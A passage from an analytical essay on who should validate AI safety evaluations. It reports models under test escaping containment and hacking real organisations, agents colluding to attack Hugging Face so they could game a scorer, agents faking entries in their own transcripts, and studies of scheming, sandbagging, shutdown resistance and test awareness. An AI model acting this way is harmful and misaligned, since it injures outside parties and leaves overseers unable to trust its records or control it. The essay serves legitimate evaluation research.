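The benchmarks show that one reviewer per question is not enough, and that three can miss a lot. If each reviewer independently had an even chance of noticing a fault, three would all miss it one time in eight, and six would all miss it one time in 64. In practice, adding reviewers helps less than this, because a fault that is hard for one expert to see is often hard for the others too.

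More reviewers also produce more false alarms. If six reviewers each wrongly object to 5 per cent of sound questions, and they err independently, about 26 per cent of sound questions will draw at least one objection. Someone then has to settle the objections. OpenAI used another team of engineers, Alibaba used its own experts, and the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam let question authors reply. An author's reply can supply a fact that the reviewer missed, but an author who knows the subject better may also talk a reviewer out of a sound objection.

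Knowing which problems a strong model kept failing probably helped the engineers in OpenAI's second review. Zhai and colleagues used a similar clue when they looked for questions on which several models disagreed with the official answer. Experts are likely to find more faults when testers can tell them where to look.

Extra reviewers are also of limited use if they come from the wrong part of the field. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Even with internet access, virologists answering questions matched to their own specialities scored only 22.1 per cent on average. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new AI model, reports a SecureBio finding from a related test on work with human pathogens. A score of 31 per cent on that test exceeded the median score of expert biologists answering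 questions from their own area.

These low scores could mean that the questions require experience that few specialists have. They could also mean that some of the official answers are disputable, as in Humanity's Last Exam. In either case, a validator described simply as a virologist may be unable to check much of a virology test. For some questions, the right reviewer may be someone who has used a particular technique on a particular family of viruses.

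A specialist might also notice what a reported score leaves out. The Beam report excludes 172 of the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test because they need images. Virologists often judge the condition of cells by eye, so the omitted questions may well test a skill that matters in the laboratory. The report says its score should not be read as a result for the whole test.

Competent medical experts can disagree without either having made an obvious mistake. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies in sensitive mental health conversations agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Two graders who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50 per cent of the time, so the clinicians' agreement rate was roughly halfway between chance and full agreement. Phan and colleagues also note that physicians often disagree about complex health questions.

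A developer who uses one clinician's grades may be reporting that clinician's opinion. If several clinicians grade each reply and the developer publishes how often they disagree, a validator can at least see how much the result depends on the choice of graders. A claim that 95 per cent of replies are safe would be weak if a different panel might have put the figure at 85 per cent.

### A laboratory trial with novices

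Improving the questions would still not show whether a model can help a beginner do practical work. Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation Active Site in Massachusetts, tested this in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A randomly chosen group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

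Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three main tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The researchers used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate, so that nobody would carry out the whole process with anything dangerous.

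Specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security sat on a board that advised on the study's design, assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Knowledge of laboratory work also shaped the tasks. Participants received a goal but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included things they didn't need. The researchers defined success by measurements, such as the share of cells still alive, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

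The researchers also had to lower the amount of virus that counted as success, because they had supplied too little starting material for the original target to be fair. They made the change after the sessions ended but before they learned which participants had used AI, and they based the new target on what their own staff could achieve. The original target might have made the novices look less capable than they were, and a statistician checking the analysis would have had little reason to question it.

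Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

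Because so few people finished the main tasks, the researchers later combined the results from all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval), a range that includes a moderate reduction in success as well as a large increase. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

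A reader might find these results reassuring. Models that beat experts on written biology tests did not help novices complete the main tasks, and the combined estimate makes a threefold improvement on a typical task unlikely. Both groups also named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and participants with AI came to see the AI as less useful over the weeks.

Another reader could find the same results worrying. The trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the main tasks, so its main result can't rule out a substantial effect. The AI group's progress through the intermediate steps suggests that more of its members might have finished with extra time. Many participants made limited use of the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for help. A determined attacker would probably try harder, and could use a newer model.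 Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst case.

The disagreement is partly about biology and security. A 1.4-fold increase could be trivial if the people who got help would still fail at a later step, or serious if the step they got help with was their main obstacle. The trial did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one continuous project. Biosecurity specialists have to judge how much those omissions matter. Hong and colleagues say the field has not agreed on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful.

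### Whether subject experts can judge a model

Critics of relying on subject experts argue that these experts may know little about what a model can do with better tools. In the trial, participants struggled with the DNA assembly task partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A biologist who read those conversations might conclude that AI is bad at such work, but Hong and colleagues report that newer systems built for biology make far fewer of these errors, and that their own results may not apply to models with extra tools. Judging a model by its mistakes in an ordinary chat window is a failure of elicitation, and model evaluators are better placed to notice it.

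Experts can also expect too much of a model. In a survey taken before the results were known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) estimated the success rate at 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it. Both figures were much too high, and the predicted benefit of AI did not appear in the main result. The researchers had also expected growing cells to be difficult, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants managed it with only the internet.

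These mistakes weaken the case for subject experts, because some of them concerned the laboratory work itself. Experts may have forgotten what it is like to be a beginner, or may never have watched one work without a teacher. Their opinion is therefore weaker evidence about a threat scenario than about an answer key, where they can work through the problem and show why an answer is wrong.

The best approach is to divide the work between people who prepare the model and subject experts who test it, as OpenAI did when it gave its panel of biology specialists a model that did not refuse requests. Better tools may improve a model's laboratory plan, but someone still has to judge whether the plan would work.

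Trials can test experts' predictions about which steps will stop a novice, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and by then developers had released newer models. Most release decisions will therefore have to rely on untested expert predictions. Developers could ask experts to record their predictions before an evaluation begins, so that a validator can later check them against the results and see whose judgment was reliable.

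## The case for security specialists

Security specialists differ from most other subject experts, such as mathematicians, because they work against opponents who look for a way around each defence. This experience helps them judge how dangerous a model's hacking ability is and whether its safeguards will hold. It also became relevant to the tests themselves during 2026, after several models under test broke into the computer systems of real organisations.

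### From a hacking score to real danger

AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network runs from scouting the network to taking it over completely. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished in six of ten. The newer version was probably more capable, because it also completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. The rise from three to six could by itself be due to chance. These small counts need careful handling, since the May post reports that GPT-5.5 completed the network attack in three of ten attempts, while OpenAI cites only one.

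A network security specialist would ask how the attacker got in and whether anyone was watching. In AISI's simulation, the attacker already has access to the network, so the score doesn't measure whether the model can get past a company's outer defences. No staff or software defend the network, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusions about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 to small, weakly defended networks.

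Defenders could change the result a lot. Suppose a model completes all 32 steps of the undefended exercise six times in ten. If each step carried a 5 per cent chance that someone would notice and stop the attack, the model would finish about 12 per cent of the time. If the chance were only 1 per cent, it would finish about 43 per cent of the time. The score can't be used to choose between these figures, but someone who has defended a hospital's network, or broken into one with permission, could say which is closer. They might add that the model had no reason to avoid alarms, so it probably set off more than it had to. AISI plans to build simulations with active monitoring and real-time response, which would replace some of this guesswork with measurement.

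Counting completed steps can mislead too. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best run by an earlier model completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 per cent, but those steps made up only about six of the 14 hours an expert would need, because the ten it missed were the slow ones. Even the 14 hours is a rough estimate, since AISI's April post gives 20. Failures can also be misread. When Mythos Preview failed the industrial exercise in April, it had got stuck in a section involving ordinary IT systems, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

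### The attacker in a safeguard claim

Developers try to prevent misuse of their models by training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and closing the accounts of people who misuse them, but expert testers have defeated the safeguards of leading models. A claim that safeguards prevent misuse by every possible attacker is almost certainly false, and nobody can test a narrower claim until the developer specifies which attackers it covers. Ratings for safes state how long a safe resists someone with a given set of tools. Developers making a claim about safeguards likewise have to specify the attacker's skill, time, money and number of attempts.

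The budget matters because attackers can try again. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99.9 per cent of a beginner's attempts, and the attempts are independent. Someone who makes ten attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of getting through, but someone who makes 5,000 has a better than 99 per cent chance. A developer that quickly closes suspicious accounts may stop the second person long before the 5,000th attempt. A tester therefore has to know how many accounts the attacker could open and how soon the developer would notice. If the testers stopped after a day because their contract ended, the result applies only to one day's effort.

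Skill is harder to specify, because money can replace some of it. In AISI's simulated attacks, larger computing budgets raised scores without requiring any particular technical skill from the person running the model. Also, once an expert has published a way past a safeguard, a beginner may only have to copy it, so a claim about beginners can stop being true without any change to the model. Security specialists are more likely than other validators to know what attackers already share with one another.

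For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend. A security specialist can challenge such an assumption by asking whether these attackers exist, what they would want, and whether the developer should also worry about a government with far greater resources.

### Whether the test environment was sealed

A model that reaches the internet during a test can harm outsiders. It can also look up answers or get help, which makes its score unreliable. A validator has to know what the model could connect to, and in 2026 even the people running the tests did not always know.

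Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports a review that the company began after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. Three organisations were affected. The model was supposed to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network belonging to Irregular, a contractor. Anthropic had said in its instructions that the model had no internet access, but the machines it was using were connected.

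Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection. It lists checks that could have helped, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the runs live and reading the logs more thoroughly. None of these checks takes rare skill. Each company seems to have relied on the other to make sure the environment was closed. Anthropic's first review also missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August. Finding all four took a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

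Irregular is itself a security company, which complicates the argument for security specialists. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented a company name for one scenario and overlooked a little-known website that already used it. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real site. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and it says ordinary monitoring software is of limited use because a hacking test is full of suspicious activity. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three different ones, so an outside reviewer would have to reconcile the accounts.

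Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Meta confirmed a misconfiguration by its evaluator, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). One contractor's mistakes affected three developers, which suggests that none of them had checked the connection themselves. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that preventing such access was a matter of "basic control measures". Knowing how to simulate an attack evidently does not guarantee good containment, so a specialist who did not build the environment should probably try to escape it before the test begins.

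AISI left its own internet connection open so that models could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking test in July. In ten of them, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to support it, but the project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring caught it on 28 July. AISI's staff knew how they had set up the test, but their idea of what a model might do with it was out of date.

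The Hugging Face attack began in a test at OpenAI in which tens of thousands of AI agents tried to exploit flaws in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart left one another messages in a shared internal store of software packages. OpenAI had already had a warning when an agent gained administrator control of the store on 26 June and the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. It paused some tests, dealt with the flaw that had given the agents control, and switched to a fresh copy of the store. But when testing restarted on 7 July, the agents still shared a system that was not designed to keep its users apart, and by the next day they were exchanging messages again.

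The test was also faulty. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the required way, which pushed the agents to look for ways to cheat. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They didn't use this method because they expected the scoring system to check how they got their answers, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not included such a check. An agent could therefore have earned a perfect score without completing the attack the test was meant to measure.

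These incidents also provide some of the evidence about real networks that AISI's simulation lacks. Anthropic's models got in with basic techniques, and the two victims the company had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Hugging Face's security team detected its intruders, but only after hundreds of agents had joined the attack. Attentive defenders can stop such an attack, though perhaps not before it does damage.

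Better containment would not solve the whole problem. One of Anthropic's models carried on after recognising that its target was real, while a newer one stopped, so the model's behaviour mattered as well as the open connection. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. That may be true of a model that was not trying to get past them, but it doesn't show what a skilled attacker could do.

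### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation that METR published on 26 August. METR took no payment from OpenAI for it. OpenAI first offered two days at its offices, then invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in their data. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A broader search for the third visit brought the total to about 1,300, all of which included the models' written reasoning. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

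The investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents did and why from these records. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help one another. To check how complete the records were, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

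The investigators were less sure that the records were accurate. Some agents had learned to fake entries in their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such entries. The fakes they found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out more convincing ones. Anyone assessing a safeguard claim therefore has to consider the model itself as a possible attacker. If a developer says that its monitoring would catch misbehaviour, the claim depends on whether the model can alter the records.

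The AI agents that did much of the reading for the investigators made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. These agents all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not question the internal OpenAI model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack.

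The agreed scope did not cover how far the intrusion had reached, how well the safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would be enough, all of which a security specialist would want to know. The investigators also relied on accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the attack. Their work is good evidence about how the agents reasoned and cooperated, but it gives no assurance that OpenAI's test environment is now sealed. The scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, including such causes, could take weeks or months.

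### Single failures and overall risk

A critic could object that finding one way in, which is all a security tester needs to succeed, is poor preparation for judging overall risk. Breaking a safeguard once shows that it is possible, but not how often it will happen or how much harm will follow. A tester who fails to break it may have missed the weak point. AISI was similarly cautious about its own incident because it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not say how likely they were elsewhere.

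The figures from the incidents support the objection. Models took unauthorised action in ten of AISI's 122 runs (about 8 per cent), but Anthropic's first review found break-ins in only six of 141,006 (about 0.004 per cent). The tests differed so much that neither rate is a good guide to behaviour in ordinary use.

A single failure is enough to disprove some claims, though. If a developer says that a test environment is sealed, one open connection proves the claim wrong, however often a model would use it. Running more simulations also raises the chance of a rare failure. Irregular puts its incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At exactly one in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 simulations would have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one incident. An average failure rate is also misleading when someone is searching for a weak point. If a safeguard fails on one kind of request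 in a thousand, ordinary users may never come across the fault, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

This reply does not justify a claim that overall risk is low, because overall risk depends on how many people would try, how often they would succeed and what damage they would do. A security specialist can reject such a claim by finding an easy attack that the developer overlooked, but failing to find one doesn't establish that the claim is true. Testers could help by recording every attempt, including failures, along with the time it took and the tester's skill. A statistician could then estimate how much effort a successful attack usually takes, which nobody can do from a report of one break-in.

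## The case for measurement scientists

Working out how often a safeguard fails is a statistical problem. Many other questions in safety evaluation also call for measurement scientists, including specialists in psychometrics (the study of tests of ability and personality). The argument for involving them is that a safety score is a measurement, often of something nobody can observe directly. Testers can watch a model break into a simulated network, but they have to infer from its behaviour whether it is honest, much as a psychologist infers anxiety from answers to a questionnaire.

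Model evaluators can detect distorted scores and subject experts can correct faulty answers, but a developer may still have measured something other than what its safety claim is about. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft Research, argue in *Position* that this risk makes evaluating generative AI a social science problem. They point out that social scientists have measured abstract and disputed concepts, such as ideology and democracy, for more than fifty years.

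### What makes a test valid

Construct validity, or how well a test measures what its makers say it measures, has several parts, and each needs different evidence. Suppose a developer claims its coding assistant rarely hides its mistakes. Testers give the assistant 200 programming tasks in which something always goes wrong, then count how often it hides the failure in its final report.

A test has content validity if it covers all the important aspects of what it measures. An assistant can hide a mistake by leaving it out of the report, by claiming to have run checks it never ran, or by altering a check so that faulty code passes. If the testers count only omissions, a low score is poor evidence that the assistant is honest in other ways.

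A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with an outside measure that people already trust. To check a test of whether models hide their mistakes, engineers could search several thousand real sessions for hidden mistakes and see whether the models with worse test scores also hid more mistakes in those sessions. For many dangerous behaviours no such measure exists, because the behaviour is rare or nobody wants to wait for it to do harm.

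External validity is whether a result holds outside the test. Researchers often call it ecological validity when they mean everyday conditions. For example, the test's tasks might take ten minutes each, while real users work with the assistant all day and rarely read its reports closely.

Testers can also compare the scores with those from other tests. Two tests of hidden mistakes should rank models in roughly the same order (convergent validity), and neither should just measure something else, such as programming skill (discriminant validity). According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), these two comparisons were the core of construct validity when the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl set out the idea in 1955.

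Poor discriminant validity can reverse a result. Suppose model A hides 10 of the 200 failures and model B hides 16, so A looks more honest. But A detected only 50 of the failures and B detected 160, so A hid 20 per cent of the failures it detected and B hid 10 per cent. A got the better score because it was worse at detecting failures. A psychometrician would ask for a separate test of how well each model detects them.

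### From a concept to a score

Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework from political science that separates four things testers often treat as one. The coding assistant can again illustrate them.

| Level | Meaning | In the test of hidden mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by a term | All the ways an assistant could be dishonest about its work |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition that links the term to things testers can observe | The report states or implies that a step succeeded when the log shows that it failed |
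| Measurement instrument | The procedure for producing a number | The 200 tasks, the marker's instructions and the scoring rule |
| Measurement | The resulting score | The assistant hid 8 per cent of the failures |

Different people can find faults at different levels. Wallach and colleagues give the example of measuring how often an AI system produces text that demeans social groups. Without reading any code, people with disabilities might object that the definition omits the common pattern of calling them "inspirational". An auditor who reads the code might find a bug that drops one of the listed patterns from the total, which is a fault in the instrument rather than the definition.

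Machine learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test without defining the concept precisely, according to Wallach and colleagues. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave only general definitions of a stereotype. The online workers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. When nobody writes down a precise definition, such choices appear only in the test materials, where a biosecurity specialist or a member of the public is unlikely to notice them.

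### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that AI testing lacks this discipline. It reviews 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models, found by searching 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined how each paper defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

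Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, a reader can't easily tell whether one model beat another by chance. About 78 per cent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness" in alignment tests. So only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks had a definition most experts would accept.

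The choice of tasks was often weak as well. In 12.3 per cent of the benchmarks, all the tasks came from data that was easy to get, and in another 27.0 per cent some of them did. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the scores won't show how well a model handles large numbers. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4 per cent came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

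These figures may not describe the safety evaluations that developers run themselves, because the review covered academic papers and only 8.1 per cent of the benchmarks were about alignment. The reviewers' judgments were also imprecise. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Errors of that size could change some of the percentages, but probably not enough to make statistical testing look common.

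The 29 reviewers were experts in machine learning and language processing, so people in those fields can find such faults when they have a checklist based on measurement theory. But peer reviewers from the same fields, following their usual practice, had already accepted all 445 papers, including those in which the 29 later found faults. This is a strong argument for using the methods of measurement science, but a weaker one for requiring a psychometrician to apply them.

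### Scheming and the ape-language studies

Tests of scheming depend heavily on these methods. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the model's developers or users did not intend, so a tester has to infer both the goal and the strategy. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique by researchers at AISI, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

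A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings, though she may have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. When he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Nim might have been signing more or less at random until someone gave him food, and earlier researchers had not ruled out that explanation. Funding for this kind of research largely ended after Terrace published his results in 1979.

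Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in research on scheming. A well-known example is OpenAI's report that GPT-4 lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a test that blocks bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. The full transcript isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher prompted the lie.

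The critics also found missing or inadequate control conditions, the comparisons that show what caused a result. In a study of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. The comparison group was told to answer correctly. The result shows that models can underperform on request, but they may simply have been following instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, researchers counted unexpected moves as hacks, though some may just have been bad moves. They also had better evidence, since OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games.

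Weak theory makes such results hard to interpret. If researchers tell a model to finish its work at all costs and also to shut down, they may describe its wavering as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless comparison, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it wavers just as much there, the shutdown result may reflect conflicting instructions rather than self-preservation. They also criticise language that implies beliefs and desires. A model that can tell whether someone else's transcript came from a test doesn't necessarily know when it is being tested.

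Summerfield and colleagues say that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the papers, and that many of its members already expected dangerous AI soon. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they discuss had been formally peer reviewed. If a behavioural scientist from outside the group validated such studies, they might be quicker to ask what else could explain the results.

### Replies and later studies

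Researchers who study scheming have accepted much of this criticism, but they defend the use of single examples to show that something can happen. Summerfield and colleagues reply that one bad line call doesn't show whether a tennis player cheated or made a mistake. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. One reliable transcript of blackmail refutes the claim that a model never blackmails anyone, but showing how often it would do so, or why, requires repeated runs and a control condition.

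The criticism of language that attributes beliefs to models has met more resistance. Deception means leading someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false, so researchers can hardly discuss it without mentioning beliefs. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. But users mostly deal with one character, the assistant, and need to know how that character behaves whether or not there is an actor behind it.

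Some would also accept weaker evidence because the possible harm is so great. Summerfield and colleagues object that the stakes should not affect how anyone judges the evidence. The stakes can still justify precautions, such as those Anthropic took with Claude Opus 4.

Later work has put several of the recommendations into practice. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues published their hypotheses and planned analysis for *Propensity Inference* (2026) before reporting results, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The study also comes from AISI, and its lead author co-wrote one of the papers that Summerfield and colleagues had criticised.

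The researchers built 11 scenarios in which a model could act against people's wishes, for example by suppressing a message that recommended shutting it down. They varied 12 features at random. Six were strategic, such as a threat to replace the model, and should matter to a model that is pursuing a goal. The other six were non-strategic, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant text. Across 628,653 runs of 23 models, the strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the behaviour. Whether the act would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence that the models weren't carefully working towards an outcome. But the clues about whether it would succeed were subtle, and the models may have missed them.

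Järviniemi and colleagues also dealt with a problem called circular analysis. Their first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they had to revise them until some appeared. Suppose a scenario includes a threat to the model, and researchers keep adjusting the other details until the model misbehaves. When they then remove the threat, the misbehaviour will probably become rarer even if the threat never mattered, because they tuned those details with the threat in place. The team reduced this problem by testing each adjustment on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

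Better statistics did not settle what the behaviour meant. In one scenario, a user asked the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Newer Claude models often failed to send it when their goals conflicted with the user's, which the researchers counted as unsanctioned behaviour. A statistician who saw only the totals would not have known that the models had often asked the user for clarification, which may have been sensible. The researchers found this by reading the transcripts.

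A larger test has problems that a measurement scientist would notice quickly. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) created 400 scenarios and separately varied the model's long-term goal, the pressure on it, the hints it received and how closely it was monitored. They kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed in it, so their figures can't show how common scheming is. They report that giving a model a long-term goal was the strongest driver of scheming, but the models used to select the scenarios already had such a goal, along with a hint, so circular analysis may have inflated the effect. They also meant every task to be solvable honestly, yet people who rated 40 of the scenarios gave solvability only 2.70 out of 4. If a model can't do the task honestly, its cheating is weaker evidence of a hidden goal.

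### Zero failures in 100 runs

Testers often see no dangerous behaviour at all, but this doesn't show that the model never engages in it. If the true rate of the behaviour under the test conditions is p, the chance of seeing no cases in 100 independent runs is (1 − p)^100. This chance is about 37 per cent when p is 1 per cent, and it falls to 5 per cent when p reaches 2.95 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, testers who see no cases in 100 runs can therefore rule out rates above about 3 per cent, but no lower rate. For other sample sizes, three divided by the number of runs is a good approximation of this limit.

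A rate of 3 per cent would mean about 30,000 incidents in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. A model that misbehaved once in 10,000 uses would pass the 100-run test 99 per cent of the time and still cause about 100 incidents in a million uses. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about three million runs without a failure.

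The bound gets worse if the runs are not independent. Suppose the testers ran ten scenarios ten times each, and the model always did the same thing in a given scenario. They would have only ten independent observations, and could only rule out rates above about 26 per cent.

More runs would not help if real conditions differ from the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that a test score supports statistical predictions about other tasks from the same set, but real tasks don't come from that set. It describes a hacking test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of one type of software flaw. With a better harness, the model exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt. Any bound calculated from the earlier set-up would have been far too low, however many runs it included. Similarly, when Järviniemi and colleagues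 tested behaviour, their first scenarios typically produced no cases, but their revised ones did.

### Whether methods made for people suit AI models

Psychologists developed many of these methods for human traits that change slowly. A good personality questionnaire can stay in use for decades, but an AI model may be replaced before a study can show whether a safety test predicts its real behaviour. The newest models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and developers have since released several more. Summerfield and colleagues concede that models change much faster than chimpanzees, and that adding every possible control could delay a study until it has little effect. Wallach and colleagues warn against simply giving models tests designed for people.

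Fast change is a reason to limit how long a result counts. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. The definition, the tasks and the plan for analysing results can carry over to the next model, but someone has to check that they still work. Models are also easier to experiment on than people in some ways. A tester can run the same model thousands of times, with no memory carried over between runs, and change one detail at a time. These comparisons don't require the model to stay the same from year to year.

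The small number of models is harder to address. Psychometricians usually study how scores vary across hundreds or thousands of people. Järviniemi and colleagues had 23 models from four companies, and models from the same company often share data and training methods. Correlations between test scores across so few related models are weak evidence that the tests measure the same thing.

Models that notice a test cause a more serious problem. People also try to look good in tests, but a model may behave well only when it suspects one. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80 of 100 runs and behaves well in all 100. Only the other 20 runs provide evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour when unsuspecting rises from about 3 per cent to 14 per cent. The testers may not know which 20 runs to count, because a model can suspect a test without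 mentioning it.

A control condition may not correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. If the model suspects a test in both conditions, the comparison shows only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. If it suspects a test more often in the condition with a threat, the effects of the threat and the suspicion are hard to separate. Järviniemi and colleagues found that their scenarios affected how often Claude models mentioned being tested, in ways they had not predicted. Statisticians can calculate how much such suspicion weakens a safety claim, but they need model evaluators with access to the model's reasoning and internal workings to find out how often it occurs.

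## The case for accredited auditors and public bodies

Specialists in model testing, biology, security and measurement each find errors that the others would miss, but the people who rely on their work usually belong to none of these fields. A legislator who reads that a reviewer approved a developer's safety claim can't rerun the test, and probably can't tell a sound objection to the statistics from a weak one. Patients have the same difficulty judging surgeons, so they rely on a licensing body that examines surgeons in advance and can later revoke their licences. For the same reason, supporters of accredited auditors and public bodies want a similar arrangement for the people who validate safety evaluations.

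A recognised qualification would also limit a developer's choice of reviewer. If one reviewer thinks the elicitation was too weak and another thinks it was adequate, the developer can hire the second, and outsiders have no agreed standard by which to object. A public list of qualified validators would at least limit the developer to people whom someone else had judged competent.

### How professions set their boundaries

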